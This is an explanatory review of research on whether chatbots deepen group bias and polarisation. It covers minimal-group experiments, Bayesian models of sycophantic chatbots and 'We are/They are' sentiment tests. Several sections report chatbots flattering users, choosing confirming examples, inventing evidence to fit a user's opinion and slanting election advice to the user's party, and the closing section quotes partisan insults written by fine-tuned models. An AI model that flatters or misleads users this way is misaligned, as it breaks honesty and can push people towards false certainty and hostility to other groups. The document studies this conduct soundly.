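# Does Generative AI Strengthen Group Bias and In-Group Thinking in Its Users?

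## What the question means and how group bias is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. People now discuss politics, quarrels at home and their opinions of other groups with chatbots, which tend to agree with the user. Researchers therefore want to know whether using chatbots makes people more loyal to their own group, more hostile to other groups or more extreme in their views.

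An example from the 2026 US midterm elections illustrates the worry. In the last days before the vote, researchers at Princeton sent the same questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 160 participants, sometimes with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and sometimes with it off. Two other language models scored the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). One participant, a Democrat, asked about the Senate race in Michigan and named protecting democracy as the most important issue. ChatGPT favoured neither party with memory off (a score of 0) but recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on (−3). A Republican who asked about Ohio's Senate race, with drug costs as the main concern, got an answer that scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it,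 so memory moved that answer towards the user's party too, but only to neutral.

The judges found only 2 open endorsements like the one in Michigan among 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The scores describe only the answers, so we can't tell from them whether the Democrat came away thinking worse of Republicans, which is much harder to find out.

Many people could have such an exchange. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them. Estimates of use for elections in particular range from 8% to 40% of US adults, depending on how pollsters word the question.

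### In-group bias

An in-group is a group a person identifies with, and an out-group is one they do not. In-group bias means judging or treating one's own group better than another without good reason. The main difficulty is deciding whether a preference has a good reason. A voter who likes a party for its health policy has a reason, but it is hard to tell how much of the voter's warmth toward the party comes from that policy.

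The psychologist Henri Tajfel avoided this by making up groups that nobody could have a reason to prefer. In 1971 he and his colleagues asked 14- and 15-year-olds whether they liked paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky, then privately told each of them which group they belonged to. The assignment was in fact random, according to Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas in *Minimal Group Effect*. Group members had no face-to-face contact during the experiment, and nobody knew who else was in which group. Each participant then divided money between two anonymous people, one from each group, by choosing among pairs of amounts. In an example from Otten (2016), *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, a participant could give the in-group member 12 points and the other person 11, or give them 11 and 9 respectively. The second option gives the in-group member one point less but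 doubles their lead over the other person.

Fairness guided many of the choices, but participants still favoured their own group, and sometimes gave up some of its profit to widen its lead over the other group. In *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, published in Scientific American, Tajfel drew the strong conclusion that merely dividing people into groups seemed to be enough to trigger discrimination.

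In *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, Roets, Bostyn and colleagues (2020) reran the Klee and Kandinsky set-up with simpler choices in two samples of a little over 200 people each. A typical choice offered 4 points each, 6 and 4 (the largest total), or 7 and 2 (the most for the in-group member, at the other's expense). Participants chose the equal split about three-quarters of the time, but their remaining choices showed a bias toward their own group. In one sample, they chose the largest total 19% of the time when the bigger share went to their own group and 13% when it went to the other. In the second sample, the figures were 27% and 14%.

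Tajfel and John Turner built social identity theory on results like these. The theory holds that people draw part of their self-regard from the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to compare well with others. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* offers a rival reading. It reviews experiments in which Yamagishi and colleagues paid the allocators a fixed sum, so that nobody could return a favour, and the favouritism disappeared. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's picture of human nature, adds that the set-up may overstate everyday bias because it keeps people from using their normal criteria, such as merit, need or earlier contact. Both objections count against the broader claims, but the basic effect is robust. A 2025 study that Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its strength varied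 considerably.

A 2017 meta-analysis (a pooled review of earlier experiments) found that group bias grew most reliably when experimenters made group membership more prominent. Prompting people to think about loyalty, or to see the out-group as immoral, also raised it, and stressing equality lowered it. These findings are relevant to chatbots because text can do all of these things.

### Group polarisation

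Tajfel's design kept group members from talking to one another during the experiment. When like-minded people do talk, they tend to become more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. The research goes back to a 1961 master's thesis by James Stoner at MIT. Participants read about an engineer who could leave a safe job for a better-paid one at a shaky new company, and they named the lowest odds of success at which he should take it. After discussing the problem in groups, they accepted longer odds than they had on their own. Later researchers found that groups that started out cautious became more cautious, so discussion generally moves members further in the direction they already leaned.

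One classic explanation is that members hear new arguments. Each member knows a few reasons for the shared view, and because the reasons differ from person to person, everyone has heard more of them by the end of the discussion. The other explanation is social comparison. Members want the group's approval, so they find out where it stands and take a slightly stronger version of its position. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found good evidence for both.

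The two explanations have different implications for a person alone with a chatbot. If new arguments cause the effect, a chatbot could replace a whole group of allies, because it can supply reasons for the user's view for as long as the user keeps asking. If the wish for approval causes it, a chatbot should matter less, unless the user cares what it "thinks" or it describes what other members of the group believe. A setting in which a person hears mostly views they already hold is usually called an echo chamber, and under the new-arguments explanation, one person and one chatbot are enough to create one.

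### What the word "polarisation" covers

Researchers use "polarisation" for several quantities, often without saying which. According to *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale*, two-thirds of studies do not define the term. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more than ten varieties. Four measures are enough for most research on chatbots.

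Affective polarisation is the gap between warmth towards one's own party or group and warmth towards the other. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers also ask people to rate the other side's honesty and similar traits, or to say how they would feel about a marriage across party lines. Ideological polarisation is the distance between the groups' positions on issues. Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe those positions are, and they often overestimate the distance. Attitude extremity is how far one person's view lies from the midpoint of a scale.

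A chatbot that made users fonder of their own party could produce the same thermometer gap as one that made them despise the other party, so the two ratings should be examined separately. In the US national election survey data behind the University of Arizona's *Affective Polarization*, average warmth towards one's own party was 70.7 degrees in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024, while warmth towards the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6. The gap grew from about 23 degrees to about 50, almost entirely because of growing dislike of the other party. This differs from the pattern in minimal-group experiments, where, on Otten's reading, people favour their own group when handing out rewards but show no reliable bias when handing out punishments. The evidence on punishments is mixed, however, as Roets and colleagues found much the same bias for penalties as for bonuses.

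Thermometer ratings also depend on whom people are asked to rate. The survey asks about "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party" (Good Authority, *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further*, 2025), and people often dislike the other party's politicians more than the neighbours who vote for them.

An invented example shows that the four measures can move in different directions. Two parties, the Greens and the Oranges, answer a tax question on a scale from 0 (cut taxes a lot) to 10 (raise them a lot), with a midpoint of 5. Over some months, the average Green moves from 7 to 8 and the average Orange from 3 to 6. The Greens do not notice the Oranges' move and still believe the average Orange is at 2. The Greens' rating of their own party stays at 70 degrees, but their rating of the Oranges drops from 45 to 35.

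| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation among Greens | 70 − 45 = 25 | 70 − 35 = 35 |
| Ideological polarisation | 7 − 3 = 4 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Perceived polarisation among Greens | 7 − 2 = 5 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Attitude extremity of the average Green | 7 − 5 = 2 | 8 − 5 = 3 |

The parties are now half as far apart on tax, but the Greens like the Oranges less, believe the gap has grown, and hold a more extreme view themselves. Researchers who asked only about tax policy would correctly report that the country had become less divided, while those who used only feeling thermometers would correctly report the opposite.

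### How a chatbot could affect group bias

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, from which it picks up facts, styles and the ways people write about groups they like and dislike. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples or rewards. Typically, people rate the model's answers, and the training pushes it towards the kind they rate highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, as *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) points out. This is one source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. The company also gives the model standing instructions that apply to every conversation. ChatGPT also condenses earlier conversations into a memory, including details the user never asked it to keep,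 and uses this to tailor later answers. Even with memory off, the Algorithms+Elections Project notes, models can often access a user's full name and approximate location. Personalisation means changing answers according to information the system has or infers about the user.

Generative AI could pass group bias to its users through the text it produces. A model that has learned to describe one nationality or party more kindly than another will do so for every user, whatever their own loyalties. A single set of questions that doesn't identify the user can reveal this bias.

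Or the model may mirror the user, giving Democrats somewhat Democratic answers and Republicans somewhat Republican ones. A test for this has to vary who is asking, because the opposing slants may cancel out on average. The user's tone also matters. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI reports that its models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, sometimes by escalating the user's heated language. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but the total includes non-political responses such as recipes and code, so the share in heated political conversations could be far higher.

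Third, chatbots may change who talks to whom. Someone who asks a chatbot a political question may no longer ask a colleague from the other party, or a relative from their own. Erdogan and colleagues call the habit of engaging with like-minded people and avoiding others "interactional polarisation". Whether chatbots strengthen that habit depends on which conversations they replace, which researchers can learn only from data on people's contacts, not from tests of the chatbot's answers.

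Group bias is different from growing surer of a private idea, although sycophancy may cause both. Au Yeung and colleagues review reports of people who developed delusions during prolonged chatbot use. The common themes are a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a belief that the chatbot is conscious or divine, and a romance with it. These users became more certain, and often more withdrawn from other people, but they had no in-group to be loyal to or out-group to dislike. The evidence so far is mainly press stories and individual case reports, which cannot establish that the chatbot was the cause. Even if it was, the finding would be about the user's certainty, not group bias. To show group bias, researchers have to measure something about groups, such as how warmly the user feels towards them or how the user divides money between their members.

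### Compared with what?

Any claim that chatbots raise or lower group bias compares chatbot use with something else, and the choice of comparison can reverse the answer. In another hypothetical case, people rate the other party at 44 degrees after a week with no political media, 42 after a week of discussing politics with a chatbot, and 39 after a week on social media. The chatbot lowered ratings by 2 degrees compared with a no-chat control (participants who answer the same questions without talking to a chatbot), but raised them by 3 compared with social media.

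Comparing an agreeable chatbot with one that is not, with everything else equal, isolates the effect of agreeableness. This is useful to a company deciding how to train its product, but it doesn't show whether either chatbot is better than none. A search engine is the natural comparison for people who would otherwise have looked the matter up. However, 65% of Americans report seeing AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, so the group without a chatbot may also be reading a language model's text.

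A field experiment on social media, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), at least offers a sense of scale. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American partisans installed a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds without the platform's cooperation. A language model identified hostile political posts, defined as those expressing at least four of eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for political violence. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

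Participants who saw less hostility ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards people in the other party than their control group, while those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers liken these shifts to 3 and 3.6 years of change in American partisan feeling. That roughly matches long-run surveys, which show a fall of 27.4 degrees over 46 years, or about 0.6 a year. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly double the estimate.

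Two details matter for chatbots. The treatment changed how much hostility people saw. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram instead changed how much people saw from sources on their own side, and found no effect on polarisation. Seeing contempt for the other party may therefore polarise people more than seeing agreement with their own. The reordering also had no significant effect on how much or how often people used X. The final survey came one day after the treatment ended, and Beckwith cautions in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the shifts last.

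## Formal models of how an agreeing chatbot changes beliefs

Economists and cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of how a chatbot that keeps agreeing with someone changes that person's beliefs. The builders have to write down every assumption, so we can check which ones lead to extreme beliefs. We can't use the models to measure how large the effect is in real people. Most of the models start with an idealised user who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule.

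### Updating on a chatbot's answer

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. A person starts with a probability that a claim is true, called the prior, and works out how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the evidence would be four times as likely, the odds of the claim should quadruple. If the evidence would be equally likely either way, the belief should not change.

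Suppose a user gives a claim a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and asks a chatbot they believe is right 80% of the time. The chatbot agrees. The user expects it to agree with true claims 80% of the time and false claims 20% of the time, so its agreement multiplies the user's odds by four, giving 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86.

A user who knows that the chatbot agrees with everybody should keep their belief at 0.6, because the chatbot would agree whether or not the claim was true.

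Now suppose the chatbot agrees automatically half the time and otherwise gives its honest answer, which is still right 80% of the time. The user knows this but can't tell which kind of answer they received. The chatbot will agree 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. Agreement is only 1.5 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so it raises the user's belief to 0.69. Disagreement would lower the belief to 0.27, the same as disagreement from a fully honest chatbot, because the chatbot never disagrees automatically. A user who knows about the sycophancy should treat agreement as weak evidence and disagreement as strong evidence.

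Users become overconfident when they mistake the chatbot's automatic agreement for an honest opinion. Their confidence rises to 0.86 after the first "yes", and if they count each further "yes" as new evidence, it reaches 0.99 after the third.

A second user starts at 0.4 and so leans towards thinking the claim is false, and an agreeable chatbot will answer "false" too. The table covers the case where the chatbot's honest answer would be "true". When the chatbot agrees automatically half the time, the second user sometimes hears "false" and sometimes "true", so the table shows the average.

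| Chatbot's behaviour and what both users believe about it | User who began at 0.6 | User who began at 0.4 | Gap (0.20 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest, and they know it | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Agrees automatically half the time, and they know it | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Always agrees, and they know it | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Agrees automatically half the time, but they think it honest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
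| Always agrees, but they think it honest | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The users move closer together when they receive some shared information and allow for the chatbot's flattery. They move apart when the chatbot gives them opposite answers and they take those answers at face value. In the second row, the average gap narrows, but in half of the pairs the second user hears "false" and drops to 0.31, so those two users end up further apart than they began.

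*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that Bayes' rule requires an exact starting confidence and an exact measure of how informative the source is, and that people in ordinary conversation usually know neither.

### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

A chatbot can also agree with a user without saying so, by supplying examples that fit what the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models this as a sampling problem. A user sees some initial evidence, finds several hypotheses plausible to different degrees, and tells the chatbot one of them. An honest chatbot draws its next example from the world, while a sycophantic one draws an example that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true. In both cases, the user assumes the example came from the world and updates their beliefs by Bayes'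 rule.

With the honest chatbot, the user closes in on the truth, or on the nearest thing to it among the hypotheses they are considering. With the sycophantic one, a user who keeps receiving examples built on the same hypothesis grows more and more certain of it. Yet the average belief across many users does not move at all:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any hypothesis, d₀ is the initial evidence and d₁ is the chatbot's example. Users voice each hypothesis about as often as they find it plausible, so the examples come back in the proportions they already expected and don't change the average belief. If 100 people each start out 60% sure of a claim, about 60 end up nearly certain that it is true and about 40 nearly certain that it is false. Their views have become much more extreme, but the group's average is still 60%. This requires only that users be mistaken about where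 the examples come from, not that they engage in wishful thinking.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Many people guess something like "numbers that go up by two". The true rule was broader and allowed any three even numbers. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The chatbot's instructions differed across five groups of participants.

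| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Show sequences that fit the rule but break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% | not given here |
| Show sequences that fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| None about which sequences to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

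The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm. Participants who used it grew more confident even though about 94% finished with the wrong rule. Every sequence in the confirming group fit the correct rule, so that chatbot misled people without telling them anything false. A chatbot's tone seems to have mattered less than its choice of examples, since the group that received praise did no worse than the group that used the ordinary chatbot.

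The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. The researchers had predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming sequences than with disconfirming ones, but the difference (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. The large gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot was significant, but it came from an exploratory comparison. More people also dropped out of the random group before the final confidence rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group), which makes its average rating less reliable. The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well, because the typical first guess is narrower than the true rule, so examples that fit the guess can never show that it is wrong. Batista and Griffiths leave open whether the same thing happens with political beliefs, which people already hold more firmly.

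### Spirals of false confidence

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a long conversation, in which each reply affects what the user types next. The subject is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round goes as follows:

1. The user voices an opinion, picking it at random in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe will voice that view 70% of the time.
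2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth 60% of the time.
3. An impartial reply passes on one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, and the chatbot invents it if necessary.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The rate of sycophancy, written π, is the share of replies that are sycophantic. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven rates, from 0 to 1. Each simulated user began 50% sure of the falsehood, and a spiral counted as "catastrophic" if the user became at least 99% sure of it. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. Such spirals were significantly more common at a rate of only 0.1, and occurred in half of all conversations when every reply was sycophantic. When every reply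 is sycophantic, no real evidence reaches the user, so the first opinions they happen to voice determine whether they end up believing the truth or the falsehood.

At most half of the modelled users spiral into certainty about something false, although United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed". When half do, the other half become certain of the truth, but only by luck.

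These results depend heavily on a few assumptions. One is misplaced trust. The "ideal" user in these first simulations does the arithmetic perfectly but believes that every reply is impartial. Another is feedback between the user's opinions and the chatbot's replies. To isolate its effect, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused some spirals, but fewer than the agreeing chatbot at every rate tested. Real conversations provide some support for this feedback. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted a statistical model to chat logs containing delusions and found that influence in both directions explained them much better than influence only from user to chatbot. Those logs can't show how common the pattern is among ordinary users.

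The last assumption is that the user learns nothing from anyone else for 100 rounds. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) identifies this limitation in existing models of these spirals. A friend who disagreed, or a newspaper, would supply evidence that the chatbot had not selected.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. They first barred the chatbot from inventing evidence, so it could only choose which of two true pieces to report. Spirals became rarer, but they were still more common when the chatbot was more sycophantic, because a careful selection of facts can support a false belief.

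Next, the researchers told the user about the sycophancy. This user knows how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters, and so has to estimate both that rate and the disputed fact. Spirals became much rarer, but remained significantly above the impartial baseline at flattery rates from 0.1 to 0.5. They declined at rates of 0.6 and above because constant flattery is easy to spot. Occasional flattery is harder to deal with because the user is right to give the chatbot's answers some weight and will sometimes be unlucky. When the researchers combined the remedies, the truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the inventing one, probably because selective facts leave fewer signs of flattery.

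Bayes' rule limits how often informed users can become confident in something false. Someone who starts at even odds and has an accurate picture of how the chatbot might behave will wrongly reach 99% confidence in at most about 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over the rates of sycophancy they consider possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increases can be small, but reply that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a good reason to worry about rare delusions, but it doesn't imply that the typical informed user becomes more extreme.

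### Users who discount the flattery

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers a model with the opposite emphasis, to explain why an ordinary chatbot drew people with opposing inclinations together in the paper's experiment. Two users start with different estimates of some quantity, such as the best tax rate, one high and one low. The chatbot has one imperfect estimate of the right answer, which it shifts up when reporting to the high user and down when reporting to the low one. The size of the shift is the chatbot's level of sycophancy.

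The users don't know the exact shift, but they know its average. Each subtracts the shift they expect from the chatbot's answer, then takes a weighted average of the result and their own estimate. The gap between them changes by

w × [2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − initial gap]

where w is the weight they give to the advice, between 0 and 1. They give it more weight when they are unsure themselves, and less when the chatbot's information is poor or its flattery is hard to predict.

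Suppose the users start at +1 and −1, a gap of 2, and give the advice a weight of one half. If the chatbot flatters them exactly as much as they expect, the gap halves to 1, no matter how much that is. If it goes 1 unit beyond what they expect, the unexpected flattery cancels the effect of the shared information and the gap stays at 2. If it goes 2 units beyond, the gap grows to 3. In general, users move apart only when the unexpected flattery exceeds half of their initial disagreement. Naive users, who underestimate the flattery, converge less than users who judge it correctly, and diverge if they underestimate it badly enough.

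This model and the one by Chandra and colleagues are compatible because they describe different kinds of flattery and measure different outcomes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the chatbot adds a slant to a real answer, so a user who knows the slant can remove it and recover all of the chatbot's information. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the flattery replaces or hides evidence, and a user can't recover omitted facts by discounting the chatbot's answers. Conlon and Schwardmann study the average change in belief after one message, while Chandra and colleagues count the rare users who go badly wrong over the course of a hundred messages.

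The important disagreement is over whether real people expect as much flattery from chatbots as they get, and the evidence is mixed. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some participants who noticed a chatbot's flattery became sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. In a Stanford experiment that United Nations University describes, participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective, which suggests they didn't discount one more than the other.

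How people check a chatbot's answers may also affect how much it flatters them. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that gains nothing from agreement and only wants its chatbot to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the advertised ones. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by having the chatbot exaggerate, since bold answers look well informed. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by moving at least some answers towards what the user already believes, where errors are less likely to be noticed. The company benefits from its policy even though users in the model know what it is.

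### From overconfident individuals to divided groups

Except for Conlon and Schwardmann's model of two opposed users, these models describe individuals. None of them includes loyalty to a group, so they can't produce group bias without further assumptions.

The most obvious addition is to make initial beliefs follow party lines. If 100 Greens and 100 Oranges, the invented parties from the previous section, all start at 0.5 on some claim, flattery produces about as many convinced believers in one party as in the other. The population becomes more extreme but not more divided by party.

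If the Greens start at 0.6 and the Oranges at 0.4, the result depends on how the chatbot flatters. Under Batista and Griffiths's rules, about 60 Greens and 40 Oranges end up certain that the claim is true, and the gap between the party averages stays at 0.2. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot flatters more strongly, reporting the most supportive evidence rather than typical evidence. They don't report this case, but their rules imply that if the chatbot always flatters and users don't suspect it of flattering them, about 74 Greens and 26 Oranges would eventually become certain of the claim. The gap between the party averages would grow from 0.2 to 0.48.

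Even then, 26 Greens finish on the Orange side, because in this model people sometimes voice their doubts and the chatbot agrees with those too. If Greens voiced only their party's position, all 100 would end up certain of it. Personalisation could have the same effect, because a chatbot that inferred a user's party and always supported its position would no longer reinforce the user's doubts.

Users can pass the resulting errors on to other people in conversation. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, extends Chandra and colleagues' model by letting the user talk to a third person after leaving the chatbot. Ten rounds of talk with someone who had used a fully sycophantic chatbot shifted the listener's belief by about 10%. Users who knew about the sycophancy almost never became deluded, yet they passed on 85% to 95% as much distortion as naive users did. This is partly because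 Konigsberg measures distortion by comparing each listener with one whose friend had used an impartial chatbot and so had usually learned the truth. An informed user who sensibly remains undecided has less truth to pass on, which also counts as distortion.

If people talk mainly to members of their own party, such errors would tend to stay within it. But *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model* (2026) notes that contact among like-minded people is not enough to drive parties apart if everyone moves towards the average of those they talk to. They would just become more alike. For parties to diverge, people may also need to judge evidence less strictly when it supports their views. Parties can also diverge when people who already agree give each other new arguments, which matches one of the classic explanations of group polarisation.

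Members of different parties could also drift apart because they use different chatbots. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible spiral in which partisans choose different chatbots, each company trains its chatbot on feedback from its own users, and the growing differences attract still more partisan audiences. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. To test whether user feedback could drive models apart, the researchers fine-tuned pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. On survey questions that divide the parties and were not part of the training, the paired models gave different answers 12%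 to 41% of the time, depending on the type of model.

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four chatbots. Small initial differences grew when users cared enough about political fit and the chatbots responded strongly enough to feedback. When every chatbot learned from the same pooled feedback, most of the divergence disappeared. The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, not an estimate of today's market. Nobody has yet shown that users would notice the differences this training produces and switch chatbots because of them.

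All of these additions concern what people believe or which chatbot they use, so at most they produce ideological polarisation. To get affective polarisation, a modeller has to connect beliefs to feelings about groups. The disputed claim might be about the other party, for example that most of its voters would cheat in an election. Or users might assume that everyone has seen the same one-sided evidence they have, and conclude that anyone who still disagrees must be stupid or dishonest. Both assumptions are plausible, but they need to be tested on people.

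Some researchers use AI agents instead. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, had a small language model play 3,309 characters based on respondents to an American survey, while a second copy tried to make their beliefs more extreme. The gap between how warmly the characters rated supporters and opponents of a belief on a feeling thermometer grew. This is weak evidence about human users, and Seckin and colleagues present it mainly as a finding about AI agents. Research reviewed in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) found that language models' opinions differ from those of many American demographic groups, and that agents told to argue a perspective drift towards the model's own biases. A simulated user may also become more extreme simply because the model playing it is sycophantic.

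## How training changes "us and them" language in model output

The formal models describe what users come to believe, but not how they feel about groups. A chatbot could influence those feelings through its wording, for example by regularly describing "us" more warmly than "them". Researchers can look for this pattern without recruiting users. They have a language model write many sentences, count the kind and hostile ones, then change the model's training and count again.

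### Completing "We are" and "They are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, ran this test on 77 language models, up from the 56 that Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) covered in a preprint of the same title. The basic procedure was as follows:

1. They gave a model the words "We are" or "They are" and let it continue the sentence.
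2. They discarded sentences that were very short or that repeated a run of five words from another sentence. This removed 40% to 70% of the output, and they continued until they had at least 1,000 sentences of each kind.
3. A separate program, trained to recognise sentiment, labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.
4. They compared the labels for the two kinds of sentence, allowing for differences in length and variety of vocabulary.

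The researchers say a model shows in-group solidarity if its "We are" sentences are more likely to be positive than its "They are" sentences, and out-group hostility if its "They are" sentences are more likely to be negative.

Hu and colleagues express both as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Suppose 30% of a model's "They are" sentences are positive. The odds of a positive sentence are 30 to 70, or 0.43. An odds ratio of 1.93 means the odds for "We are" sentences are 1.93 times as high, or 0.83, which corresponds to 45% of sentences. Hu and colleagues describe this ratio as "93% more likely", but in this example the share of positive sentences rises by only half, from 30% to 45%.

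The table gives their pooled results from the whole study.

| Source of the sentences | In-group solidarity (odds ratio) | Out-group hostility (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models completing a bare "We are" or "They are" | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Human writing from the web | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Three model families before training on partisan tweets | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same families after training on partisan tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |
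| Chatbots in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users in real conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

Of the 56 models in the first row, 52 showed in-group solidarity and 50 showed out-group hostility. The human sentences, which came from four large collections of web text that developers commonly use to train models, had the same slant. Hu and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish 44 of the models from the human average on solidarity, or 42 on hostility. The simplest explanation is that models pick up the slant from the text they learn to predict.

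The test measures tone, which is only a rough guide to group bias. An apology to a customer for an inconvenience counted against "us", and a sentence calling some unnamed people "the true brothers, the true cousins" counted in favour of "them". Businesses also tend to write "We are" when they advertise themselves, which would make "we" sentences more positive even where there is no rival group. Hu and colleagues accept that the test gives a simplified view and cannot classify individual sentences as biased.

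### Models tuned for conversation

Few people use a model that has only learned to continue text. Before releasing a chatbot, developers normally fine-tune the model on examples of requests and good answers (instruction tuning) and then on people's ratings of its answers (preference tuning). Fine-tuned models tend to give repetitive replies when asked to finish a sentence that starts with "We are", so Hu and colleagues first showed them a random sentence from the web and then asked for a new sentence starting with those words.

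The tuned models were less biased, with odds ratios mostly below 2, and several models showed no significant solidarity or hostility. But the extra sentence in the prompt may explain some of the difference. Of the few models that could handle both prompts, one showed less of both biases with the longer prompt and another showed more of both.

Comparing each tuned model with its untuned version gives better evidence. Instruction tuning reduced hostility towards "them" but had no significant effect on warmth towards "us". Preference tuning seemed to reduce both, although here too the tuned models had received the longer prompt. Larger models' output was only very slightly more hostile towards "them" and no warmer towards "us".

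A similar test in Mandarin also found smaller gaps in tuned models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, collected 297,600 responses from ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Qwen. They asked about "we" and "they" in general and about 240 social groups, using prompts of the form "As X, we are". Nearly all the models favoured "us", but many odds ratios were only between 1.0 and 1.2, especially in the instruction-tuned models. Responses from the untuned models showed considerably more hostility to "them" than warmth about "us".

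Liu and colleagues also ran the sentences through a tool that scores how rude or disrespectful a comment is. On this measure, the gap between "us" and "them" was more persistent after tuning. Several models wrote ruder sentences for the written form of "they" that refers only to women than for the default form. Tuning may therefore make a model's sentences about other groups more positive overall without removing all the insults.

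### Training on partisan tweets

To find out how much the training text matters, Hu and colleagues further trained three families of models (GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ) on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. The models trained on each tweet once, learning only to predict its text, and nobody rated their output.

Both biases grew in every model. Before this training, "We are" sentences were 86% more likely to be positive and "They are" sentences 83% more likely to be negative. Afterwards the figures were 361% and 550%. If 20% of a model's "We are" sentences are negative, a hostility ratio of 1.83 implies that 31% of its "They are" sentences are negative, and 6.50 implies 62%.

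The prompt still named no group, but the models sometimes named one. After training on Republican tweets, the smallest GPT-2 wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." After training on Democratic tweets, it wrote "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters."

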